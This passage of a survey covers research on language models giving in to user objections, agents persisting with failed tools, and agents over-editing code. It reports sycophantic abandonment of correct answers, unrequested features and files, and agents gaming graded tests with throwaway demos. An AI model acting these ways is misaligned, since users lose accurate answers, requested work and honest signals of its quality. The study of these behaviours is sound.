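where a is the initial accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers corrected, and k is the share of right answers dropped. An objection therefore raises accuracy only if a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, with long replies, this threshold is 76 percent. Its initial accuracy was 66 percent, so it gained. OLMo's threshold on ARC was 74.2 percent and its initial accuracy was 76.6, so it lost slightly, although that loss is within the margin of error. A routine "are you sure?" thus becomes riskier as a model gets better at a task, because fewer wrong answers remain to correct.

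The gains from long replies may have little to do with the objection. Lee took the first answer directly from the model's probabilities, before it had written any reasoning, so the model first worked through the question when replying to the objection. A neutral request to think it over might have corrected many of the same answers. Lee reports no such control, so the figures show that reasoning after an objection helps, but can't isolate the effect of the objection itself.

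In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) controlled for answers that change even without an objection. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, asked for a new answer both times, and subtracted the rate of changed answers without the objection from the rate with it. They tested eleven closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly with visible reasoning switched off.

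In one set of tests, the models judged whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. Huang and Zhang didn't treat any judgement as the correct one, so these tests measure only how easily a model changes its judgement. The models that gave way to an opposing opinion were not generally the same ones that gave way to a challenge without one. A fairly confident opinion made GPT-5 mini change its judgement 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control, but a mild challenge added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Claude Opus 5 did not change its judgements in response to either.

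In the other set, six of the models followed two counters through the steps of a small program and said whether one counter had passed a threshold. These questions have right answers, and two models that both changed their answers often differed in which answers they dropped. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

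Sonnet may have corrected itself because the objections often led it to work through the numbers. It showed numerical working in 15 percent of its replies without an objection, but in 70 to 91 percent under four of the six polite objections. About nine in ten of the replies with working ended with the right answer. Haiku often replied without any visible working, and 98 percent of those replies switched to the user's view. Measuring only how often each model changed its answer would not have distinguished Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

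A user who proposes a shorter method usually offers more than an opinion, because the model can check the method. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this situation, using a set of numerical reasoning problems called AQuA. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one without giving a reason. If the model's answer was wrong, the user presented a human-written worked solution.

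| Model | Dropped a right answer, no reason given | Corrected a wrong answer, solution given |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.0% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.9% | 59.2% |

The two Llama models abandoned right answers when the user objected without giving a reason more often than they corrected wrong answers when shown a worked solution. Qwen3-8B rarely gave in without a reason but still accepted most of the solutions, so a model can resist unsupported objections and still accept corrections. These are small models, however, and every worked solution was valid, so a model could have done well by accepting anything that looked like a solution. Convincing but faulty solutions would have made the test harder.

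Ma and colleagues also found that models corrected fewer of their wrong answers when the evidence was presented as the user's own view than when it was presented as a reference note. The difference was 7 to 15 percentage points across four sets of questions. If the models had simply deferred to users, they would have corrected more answers when the evidence came from the user.

It is hard to stop a model from giving in to objections without also making it resist valid corrections. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 to keep right answers under pressure, and the share it abandoned on a fact-checking task fell by 32.9 points. But its rate of correcting wrong answers when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training it to keep right answers and correct wrong ones at the same time improved both on three of the four question sets. Lee directly changed the activity inside Qwen3-4B, which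 cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero. But the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, and accuracy stayed the same.

Instructions don't reliably solve the problem either. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect in Lee's test. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), an instruction to avoid sycophancy made a Llama model agree with users more, but made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree more.

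Larger models and reasoning models seem to give in less over several rounds of objections. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that the rate of giving in was up to 81.4 percent lower for larger models and up to 21.6 percent lower for reasoning models, compared with others in the same family. A lower rate could also mean that a model accepts fewer good corrections. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) tested whether seven assistants could distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones, and found that a willingness to change answers did not guarantee this ability.

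Pressure from other models may do more harm than good. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a model saw the answers of several others before revising its own. Unanimous wrong answers increased harmful changes much more than unanimous right answers increased helpful ones. Asking the model to reason or reflect first did not reliably fix this. The difference may arise because a model is least able to recognise the right answer to the questions it gets wrong.

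### How one model can cling to an answer and also give in

The same model can hold too firmly to its answer in one conversation and give it up too easily in another, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. In most of their tests, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, had to choose between two possible latitudes for a city.

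After Gemma made its first choice, a second prompt presented advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another model. The advice agreed with the choice, opposed it, or was missing, and the prompt stated how accurate the adviser was, from 50 to 100 percent. The prompt showed Gemma its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Hiding the answer would not work with people, because they would remember it.

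| Advice | Changed its mind, first answer hidden | Changed its mind, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All conditions together | 32.5% | 13.1% |

When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, even though the answer contained no new information about the city.

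Kumaran and colleagues then compared these changes in confidence with the changes that probability theory requires. If a model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy q chooses the other option, the new confidence should be

p × (1 − q) / [p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q].

If a model is 80 percent confident in its answer and an adviser who is 70 percent accurate disagrees, the model should lower its confidence to 63 percent and keep its answer.

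With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, on average. In this example, its confidence would fall by about 43 points to 37 percent, and it would switch answers. With the answer shown, it reacted 2.0 times as strongly as it should have, after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing the answer. Its confidence would then fall by 34 points but regain 21 from that boost, ending at 67 percent, and it would keep its answer. These averages may not hold for a given question, but they show how the two biases can combine. Gemma gave too much weight both to its own answer and to opposing advice, so it could either keep its answer or switch. It weighted supporting advice almost correctly, at about 1.1 times the proper amount.

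Even worthless advice had a large effect on Gemma. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma followed advice from an adviser no better than a coin toss (50 percent accuracy on questions with two options) more than half the time, unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent.

Gemma's attachment to the first answer disappeared when the prompt said that the answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time, compared with 31.3 percent when the answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this finding with six open models, which were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical ones from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence.

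Copying doesn't explain why Gemma sticks to its answers. In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time but changed its own correct answers only 8.8 percent of the time, so it must have been reading the question again. Still, it left an obviously wrong answer in place about a quarter of the time.

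Models may overreact to objections because of the later stages of their training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, comparing base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. When a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers, and every assistant version dropped its answers more often than its base model did. Yao and colleagues cite a conflicting study by Genadi and colleagues, in which base models gave up their answers about half the time.

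Yao and colleagues also measured how firmly a model held each answer by comparing the probability of its own answer with that of the alternative. When the user named an alternative, most of the assistant versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. If the user's suggestion had shifted the odds by a fixed amount, the models should have kept firmly held answers more often. Yao and colleagues see the switching as compliance with a disagreement rather than a change of belief in response to evidence.

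That conclusion doesn't fit every model. Gemma's willingness to switch fell steeply once its confidence was high enough, and Huang and Zhang found that objections had much larger effects on stories where a model's own judgements were divided. Part of the difference may be that Gemma was told how accurate its adviser was and could weigh that against its confidence, whereas a user's plain statement includes no accuracy figure.

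### One patient's allergy and another patient's treatment

An objection can also change how a model answers later questions. *MemTrapBench*, the collection of conversations with planted habits, includes 150 in which earlier criticism discourages the model from giving an answer that is now correct.

In one conversation, the user asks what to give a child in anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The model correctly recommends an injection of epinephrine (adrenaline). The user replies that this child has a rare condition that makes epinephrine fatal, and adds, "You're so stupid." Later, the user asks about a different, previously healthy child who has been stung by a bee. The model refuses to recommend epinephrine, although it is the right drug for this child.

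Removing the abuse but keeping the medical information raised Gemini 3 Flash's average correctness rating from 66.40 to 91.07 percent, almost the same as the 92.27 percent it received with no earlier conversation. Both versions contained the facts the model needed, so the medical information alone can't explain the failures.

The effect may not come entirely from the insults. In the published example, the polite user says epinephrine is unsafe for this child "specifically", and the assistant confirms it will avoid the drug "for this patient". The abusive version says the drug is fatal for "him", which means the same thing but makes it less prominent that the warning applies only to this child. A stricter control would keep every medical sentence identical and remove only the insults.

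Other models may not react this way. Across these conversations, Qwen3-30B scored slightly higher overall with the full abusive history (90.27) than with no history (87.17).

This failure is almost the reverse of a set effect, since the model avoids a good method after criticism instead of repeating a practised one after success. The two could reinforce each other, though. If a user criticises a model for a shortcut that failed on one problem, the model might return to the long method on later problems where the shortcut works.

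### When the user proposes a simpler method

A single search of preprints in late 2026 found no study that tests fixation and capitulation together, though it could have missed one. In the experiments above, the first answer is right or wrong, but a fixated model may reach a right answer by a needlessly long method. A user who objects to such an answer is saying only that there is a better way to reach it.

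Luchins's jars offer a simple way to test this. Count a proposal as valid if it measures the right amount and takes no more jarfuls than the model's answer. There are then four cases:

| Model's first answer | Valid proposal | Invalid proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Needlessly long: 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3, which gives 20 | 49 − 23 − 3, which gives 23 |
| Already the simplest: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 | 127 − 3 − 3 − 21, which gives 100 | 127 − 21 − 3, which gives 103 |

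Both invalid proposals are shorter than the model's answer, so a model that responds to the word "simpler" without checking the arithmetic may accept them. In the bottom-left case, the proposal works but is no shorter, because it only changes the order of the pours. A good reply would acknowledge both points. "You're right, that is simpler" is therefore true in only one of the four cases, where the first answer was too long and the proposal is valid.

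A model that always agrees would look excellent in that one case, and a model that never gives way would look excellent with the invalid proposals. Discrimination takes both into account:

discrimination = P(accepts a valid proposal) − P(accepts an invalid proposal).

In an invented example, a model accepts 80 of 100 valid proposals and 60 of 100 invalid ones. Its discrimination is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. If valid and invalid proposals are equally common, 80 of the 140 proposals it accepts are valid, or 57 percent. For a user who knows nothing else about a proposal, the model's agreement raises the chance that it is valid from 50 percent to only 57 percent.

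The share of accepted proposals that are valid depends heavily on the users. With the same model, it is 31 percent if a quarter of the users' proposals are valid and 92 percent if nine in ten are, though nearly all of the 92 percent comes from the users' own skill.

Discrimination doesn't describe a model completely, either. A model that accepts 30 of 100 valid proposals and 10 of 100 invalid ones also scores 0.20. Its agreement is more informative, since 75 percent of the proposals it accepts are valid when the two kinds are equally common, but it rejects most valid proposals. Experimenters should report both acceptance rates. With 100 proposals of each kind, the margin of error on the invented score of 0.20 is about 0.12, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

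Calculating discrimination separately for each row of the table would show whether models judge proposals worse after giving a needlessly long answer. The experimenter would also need a control in which the user asks for a final answer without objecting, because some models might find the shorter method on a second attempt anyway. Huang and Zhang's results suggest testing both an objection that only challenges the answer ("Isn't there a simpler way?") and one that names an alternative ("Wouldn't 23 − 3 do?"), because a model may respond very differently to the two.

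Kumaran and colleagues' experiment suggests that if the user says nothing, a model may keep a needlessly long answer that is still visible in the conversation. If the user proposes something else, the model may give the proposal too much weight and adopt it even if it is wrong. This is an extrapolation, because the models in the experiment chose between two latitudes, a task that involves no solution method.

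A model might also be less likely to give up a long answer because it contains more working. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers to the counter problems with different texts. When the text gave only the correct result, objections made Sonnet drop it 17 to 32 points more often, compared with only 4 to 6 points when the text contained the full correct derivation. Including a derivation with an error also made Sonnet more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer when the user challenged it without naming an alternative. The effect was less certain on new problems, but a model might similarly keep 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, which is correct at every step, when a user sensibly suggests using 23 − 3.

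For now, a model's reply of "you're right, that is simpler" is weak evidence that it has compared the two methods. The invented counts only illustrate the arithmetic, but the experiments give this conclusion some support. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, and two of the four models tested by Ma and colleagues dropped most of their right answers without being given a reason. A model can also express agreement without changing its answer. In Lee's test, OLMo-2-7B opened 80 percent of its replies to MMLU questions with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but dropped only about a fifth of its right answers.

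Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer. It also found that the probabilities the model assigns to its answers are a better guide to whether they are right, but most users can't see them.

Asking the model to carry out both methods and count the steps is more useful. Sonnet's replies with visible working were usually right, and a user can check the working for a jar problem in a few seconds. If a reply shows that 23 − 3 gives 20 in two jarfuls instead of four, the user no longer has to rely on the model's agreement.

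## Agents that take long routes or keep to old tools

A user can check the answer to a jar problem in a few seconds, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls before anyone looks at the result. The harness, the software around the model, usually records every call and its result and adds them to the model's input before the next call. After twenty successful calls to one tool, that input contains twenty problems solved by the same method, which the model chose itself rather than copying from a user's examples.

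Suppose an agent has to find the delivery dates of eleven orders. It gets the first ten by opening a website, searching for the order and reading the page. The user then attaches a spreadsheet that contains the eleventh date. This is a critical problem because the website still works too, and an agent that goes back to it is taking the long route. If the website goes down and only the spreadsheet can provide the date, the task becomes an extinction problem.

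A benchmark that scores only completion gives both routes to the eleventh date the same mark, although the long one can cost much more. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, mention an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they estimate at under 30 seconds for a person. Costs also grow faster than the number of steps, because the model reads the record again at each one. If every step adds the same amount of text, n steps mean reading n(n + 1)/2 portions of it, which is 55 portions for ten steps and 210 for twenty. (Providers often charge less for text the model has already read, which softens this.)

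### When the working tool changes without notice

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* adapts the card-sorting test, in which the rule changes without warning, to tool use. In each turn, a user asks the agent to find a time for a meeting and draft an email proposing it. The agent has fifteen tools for looking up free times, split into three groups of five (A, B and C). All fifteen take the same inputs and return the same kind of result, and differ only in their names and neutral descriptions. Only one group works at any moment, and tools in the other two return a failure with no explanation.

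Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The author, Ye Ziwei, then resumed each saved session in three ways. In one branch A works again, in another C works for the first time, and in the third, the control, B keeps working. After 25 more turns, the two branches with a change split again in the same way. Because all the branches share one history up to the split, only the change or chance can explain a difference between them.

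Ye ran the whole tree 16 times with each of four models. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working lookup tool, uses the supporting tools the request requires, and does nothing forbidden, such as sending the email. The table compares the control with the switch to C.

| Model | Completed, B still works | Completed, switch to C | Never called C after the switch | Called all three groups after the switch |
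|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 13% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 34% | 20% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 57% | 15% |

The change lowered completion by 11 points for GPT-5.5 and by 28 to 41 points for the other models. Ye distinguishes two patterns behind these drops. In the first, which DeepSeek shows most clearly, the agent commits to a single group and doesn't call the working one after a change. In the second, which GPT-5.5 shows, the agent keeps calling the working group but also calls others. GPT-5.5 called the same combination of groups throughout a period between changes only 9 percent of the time, far less often than the other models.

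One DeepSeek run had used only group A tools since the start, although they stopped working after turn 15. When C took over at turn 41, the agent called two tools from A and wrote "All failed." It then took an afternoon time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email, although the user had asked for the morning. It did much the same for the next 24 turns. A MiMo run responded to the same change by raising its lookup calls from three to eight, all to A and B.

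An agent can perseverate only if it has already formed a habit, so Ye checked which runs had sent at least 80 percent of their lookup calls to B just before the switch. DeepSeek had done so in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When these runs left out C, they nearly always went back to B, which is perseveration in the strict sense. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures look more like trouble forming a habit than trouble dropping one.

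A repeat with a different harness and only four runs per model also shows how the agents behaved before they had formed a habit. At the start, while tool group A worked, DeepSeek called it in every turn. It then missed the working group in 72 percent of turns after the change to B and in 75 percent after the change to C. Once A worked again, it missed it in none. This is good evidence of a context-induced set in that model, of the kind that Luchins's extinction problem measures. The test doesn't cover critical problems, because the old tools always fail after a change.

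GPT-5.5's extra calls are partly sensible as a backup when a tool can fail without warning, and GPT-5.5 completed most of its turns. But in the control branch, where B had already worked for 25 turns, only 52 percent of its lookup calls went to B. GPT-5.5 could see immediately whether a call had succeeded, so it could have tried B first and the others only after a failure. In six additional runs, Claude Opus 4.8 also called several groups after the switch to C, and it completed 99 percent of those turns. But when A worked again, Claude sent 97 percent of its calls to A.

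The wording of the tool descriptions strongly affects this redundancy. In a test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when the descriptions presented the groups as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 groups when the descriptions presented them as rival providers. Calling all five was reasonable in the first case because each group appeared to supply different information.

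Clearer error messages helped less. Ye reran one sequence of changes so that failed calls returned a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 made fewer calls to all three groups at once, but neither it nor DeepSeek adapted noticeably better. These reruns had only four or five sessions each.

### An instruction that helps two models out of four

Ye also added an instruction to the agent's standing orders. It told the agent to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, switch to a different group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The main measure of its effect is

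accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ,

where each s is the share of lookup calls that went to the working group after one of the k changes. An agent that always calls the working group and one other scores ½ × ½ = 0.25 after two changes, even if it completes every turn.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, with instruction | Missed a newly working group, ordinary prompt | Missed a newly working group, with instruction |
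|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The two large gains reflect different improvements. GPT-5.5 already finished most of its work, so its accuracy rose mainly because it stopped making redundant calls, as the instruction told it to do. For DeepSeek, the instruction prevented real failures. In one run, the agent tried B, then A, then C in a single turn at the switch, and used only C after that.

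This instruction helped much more than most of the warnings and hints in earlier experiments, probably because it gives the model a procedure instead of advising it to be careful. It also suits this test unusually well, because a tool here fails only when its whole group has stopped working. If a good tool failed one call in ten by chance, an agent following the same rule would abandon it about once every ten calls. The two models that hardly improved are also the weakest of the four on a general capability index, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

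### One unusual call after another

Agents can also go wrong when all their tools are working. Wilson Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using everyday and professional software. Lee focused on cases where the same model succeeded at a task in some runs and failed in others, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference.

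For each task, Lee identified the usual tools, meaning those that more than half of the successful runs had used. (The main analysis left out runs by models from the same family.) The measure of how closely a run keeps to them is

adherence = (usual tools that the run used) / (tools that are usual, used in the run, or both).

If the usual tools are search, read, write and send, and a run uses the first three plus two others, its adherence is 3/6, or 0.5, because three of the six tools are in both sets. Adherence was 0.06 higher on average in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task. Unusual calls also tended to follow one another. The base rate of unusual calls was 18.1 percent, but the chance of one was 22.7 percentage points higher, or roughly 41 percent, when the previous call was also unusual.

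Lee concludes that each departure makes the next more likely. But a single decision can produce several unusual calls in a row. An agent that decides to use a spreadsheet will probably open it, read it and save it, and if the spreadsheet isn't one of the usual tools, all three calls count as departures. The analysis adjusts for runs that use unusual tools more often overall, but not for sequences like this.

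It is also unclear whether straying from the usual tools causes failure or results from it. Successful and failed runs kept to those tools to nearly the same degree during the first half of the work, and differed clearly only by the end. This is evidence against a single fatal mistake at the start, but the same pattern would appear if runs already in trouble began trying unusual tools to recover. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could affect both its tools and its success, and proposes continuing copies of a run from the same point and guiding only one back to the usual tools.

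None of this is evidence of a set effect, since Lee measures departures from the method that usually works. The usual tools aren't necessarily the quickest, so a run that took a shortcut with an unusual tool would score lower. After an error, agents retried the failed tool about 47 percent of the time, which is closer to perseveration, but a second attempt is often sensible, especially if the first failed because of a temporary fault or a wrong input.

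### The cheapest plan

Measuring needless cost requires knowing the best route. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses travel tasks, such as choosing a hotel, for which the best route is known. In the main test, each task takes five steps. The agent has to establish the user's preferences, search, filter the results twice and make a final choice. Each step has its own tool, and combined tools carry out several consecutive steps in one call. The agent can see what every tool costs.

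Five steps can be divided into consecutive blocks in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The researchers removed the tool that does everything in one call, which leaves 15 plans to compare. With eight steps, the same exclusion leaves 127 plans.

| Model | Completed the task | Used exactly the cheapest plan | Average overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 0.31 |
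| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% | 1.18 |

GPT-5's second figure can exceed its first because an agent that misreads the user's preferences can follow the cheapest plan but choose the wrong hotel. These models have almost equal completion rates but differ widely in how often they find the cheapest plan. With eight steps, GPT-5 found it 74.8 percent of the time and Gemini 35.2 percent.

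The last column makes the failures look much less serious. A single-step tool costs between 15 and 25 units, so a five-step plan costs about 100. A combined tool costs the same as its parts to within a few tenths of a unit. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the cheapest plan in about 40 percent of tasks but overspent by only about a quarter of one percent. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can pick the lowest of many nearly equal sums. When the researchers made the differences between plans larger, the models found the cheapest one more often.

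Qian and colleagues also found that models did better when they listed more of the possible plans before choosing, which suggests that incomplete search causes many of the misses. A set effect is a poor explanation, since the agent hasn't practised a costlier plan beforehand. The misses also aren't evidence of a general tendency to elaborate, because plans with more calls cost no more on average than plans with fewer.

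When prices changed without notice halfway through a task, GPT-5 found the cheapest plan about 20 percentage points less often, and in the hardest version it succeeded 34.9 percent of the time. Habit could play a part if GPT-5 kept to its old plan, but the model may instead have noticed the new prices and miscalculated. Giving a fresh agent the same half-finished task with the new prices would help separate these explanations.

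### Steps taken and steps needed

Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the fewest steps a person would need for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. The averages ranged from 2.8 steps for tasks in an image editor to 13.2 for tasks in a spreadsheet. The researchers also examined the published runs of 16 agents and concluded that the best take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

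That range doesn't come from a plain count of steps. It compares the best agent's success rate, 41.4 percent, with its scores on an efficiency measure, 15.6 and 9.6 percent. (The lower score assumes that a person performs several actions from one look at the screen and counts them as one step.) The measure is

score = (average of steps needed / steps taken, counting failed tasks as 0) × (1 − average steps in failed tasks / step limit).

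The second factor lowers the score when an agent wastes steps on tasks it fails. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks without an unnecessary step and fails the other 60, using half of its allowed steps on each. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A reader who divides the success rate by the score gets 2 and might conclude that the agent takes twice as many steps as necessary, even though its successful runs wasted none.

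*UI-CUBE* (2025), a test based on business software, compares agents with people more directly. The agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, where people averaged 5.6 steps, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

Much of the waste in *OSWorld-Human* came from missed clicks. The agent GTA1 uses one model to decide what to click and a smaller one to find it on the screen. When GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine, the first model correctly chose to open the list of search engines, but the second kept clicking near the browser's tabs. One loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The first model repeatedly reported that the setting hadn't changed, but kept giving the same instruction. This resembles perseveration, except that the click had never worked, so the habit couldn't have come from an earlier success.

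These agents are also out of date. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of newer agents, several recent models have reported success rates higher than people's on a revised version of OSWorld. The old step counts are therefore a poor guide to current agents, although success rates don't measure how many steps an agent takes.

### Code that nobody asked for

In programming, a needlessly long solution stays in the product after the agent has finished. Suppose a user has this function, which should add up the prices of the items in stock:

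```python
def total(items):
    result = 0
    for item in items:
        if not item.in_stock:
            break
        result += item.price
    return result
```

With three items at 5, 7 and 3 units, the second out of stock, the answer should be 8. The function returns 5, because `break` ends the loop at the first missing item. The user asks an agent to fix it. The short solution is to replace `break` with `continue`, which skips the missing item and goes on to the next. An over-built solution might look like this:

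```python
class StockPolicy:
    def __init__(self, include_backorders=False):
        self.include_backorders = include_backorders

    def accepts(self, item):
        return item.in_stock or self.include_backorders

def total(items, policy=None, default_price=0):
    if items is None:
        return 0
    policy = policy or StockPolicy()
    result = 0
    for item in items:
        if policy.accepts(item):
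            result += getattr(item, "price", default_price)
    return result
```

This also returns 8, so both versions would pass a test of the total. But the longer one lets callers include items on back order, which nobody requested, and it treats an item without a price as free. The original would have stopped with an error, which a shop would probably prefer.

*PAFT* (2026), a study of training models to make smaller repairs, uses a real bug of the same kind, which can be fixed by changing `break` to `continue`. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines over-engineered code to include new classes, options, layers and preparations for future needs that the reference solution does without.

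Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this by putting one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. GPT-5.4 fixed one bug that needed only a one-line change by deleting five lines and adding 60. The one-line repair passed the same five tests. Among the models that always passed those tests, the typical repair added from 2 to 60 lines, so the bug didn't require a long answer.

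They also examined 530 correct but very large repairs by five leading models. GPT-5.5 sorted them into overlapping categories:

| What the repair did | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solved the whole task again instead of mending the code | 63.2% |
| Changed the function's outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features such as plots or reports | 23.6% |

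The ordinary prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the word "complete" may have prompted some of these additions. When Zhu and colleagues also asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, unnecessary editing fell by about a third and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models could evidently make smaller repairs here without losing accuracy. They over-edited when fixing many kinds of bug, and no earlier problems in the conversation had taught them a long method, so this is a general tendency to elaborate rather than a habit picked up from context.

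In a related experiment that supports the earlier point about rewards, researchers trained a small Qwen model to repair code. When the reward depended only on correctness, the model's edits exceeded the smallest repair by 0.189 on the researchers' scale. Adding a penalty for unnecessary changes reduced the excess to 0.050, and the model trained with the penalty also repaired slightly more bugs.

Agents working on whole software projects do better. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They divided each finished change into blocks, undid the blocks one at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They did the same with the human developers' solutions.

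| Tasks | Unneeded code, agents | Unneeded code, developers | Tests, as a share of extra edits | Code, as a share of extra edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports and similar issues) | 11.3% | 13.6% | 61% | 21% |
| DeepSWE (longer tasks, mostly new features) | 20.3% | 21.5% | 26% | 58% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra lines were in test files. Outside those files, the ratio was 1.09. The added tests caught 68 percent of the small bugs that the researchers planted in a sample of the finished code, so most of the extra code on these tasks is sensible redundancy, even if some users would rather not have it.

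The comparison with developers depends on what counts as unneeded, because a block can do something valuable that the tests don't check. A second standard also counts a block as needed if removing it alters the program's behaviour in the same way as the developers' solution does. Under that standard, the agents' code was 4.5 points worse than the developers' instead of 2.3 points better. However, the standard favours the developers because it uses their solution as the reference. On these tasks, the agents seem to write about as much unneeded code as people do.

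The unneeded blocks still matter, because 89 percent of those the researchers probed changed how the program behaves, as the missing price does in the example above. The models wrote 83 percent of the unneeded blocks while writing the fix, and few were left over from debugging, so cleaning up temporary work would remove few of them. When asked to justify each part of their changes, the models found only about a third of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code they removed was needed.

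How often agents create unrequested files depends on the kind of work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports unrequested draft or test files in up to 10 percent of coding tasks, but in up to 79 percent of runs on system tasks, such as changing a computer's setup. These are maximum rates, so they don't describe a typical agent. A temporary script can be a sensible way to check a fix, and becomes clutter only if the agent doesn't delete it afterward.

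Agents sometimes build too little instead. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a reusable software library. When they could run the tests used to grade their work, they passed with a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. A completion score can fail to show this problem, just as it can fail to show unnecessary code.

In *Claude 4 best practices*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warns that the models may create new files for testing while they work on code, and advises on how to reduce this. In *Official Claude Prompting*, a summary of Anthropic's guidance, prosperinai writes that Claude Opus 4.5 tends to add files, abstractions and flexibility that the user didn't request. The suggested remedy is to tell the model to make only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary", which is close to the sentence that worked for Zhu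 and colleagues.

Such instructions can also become excessive. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming agent, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the instructions constrained the models too much. Its coding evaluations showed no measurable loss. But if those evaluations score only whether the code works, they would not show whether the models wrote more unnecessary code.

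## Judging an agent's plan before it runs

When a chatbot gives a needlessly long answer to a jar problem, the user can read it and object. An agent carries out its plan, and a needlessly long plan that works produces no error message. Unless someone compares the plan with a shorter one before it runs, the agent takes the extra steps, with any expense or side effects they bring. But a plan isn't wrong or dangerous just because a shorter one exists, and short plans can also be wrong or dangerous.

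### Three properties of a plan

A plan may or may not work. It may or may not be close to the cheapest plan that works. It may also do more than the user asked. These properties are separate, and a plan can fail on any one of them while passing on the other two. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a folder of 40 invoices to an accountant (the example is invented):

| Plan | Works | Near the cheapest | No more than asked |
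|---|---|---|---|
| Give the accountant permission to read the folder | yes | yes | yes |
| Download the invoices and email them one at a time | yes | no | yes |
| Make the folder public and send the accountant the link | yes | yes | no |
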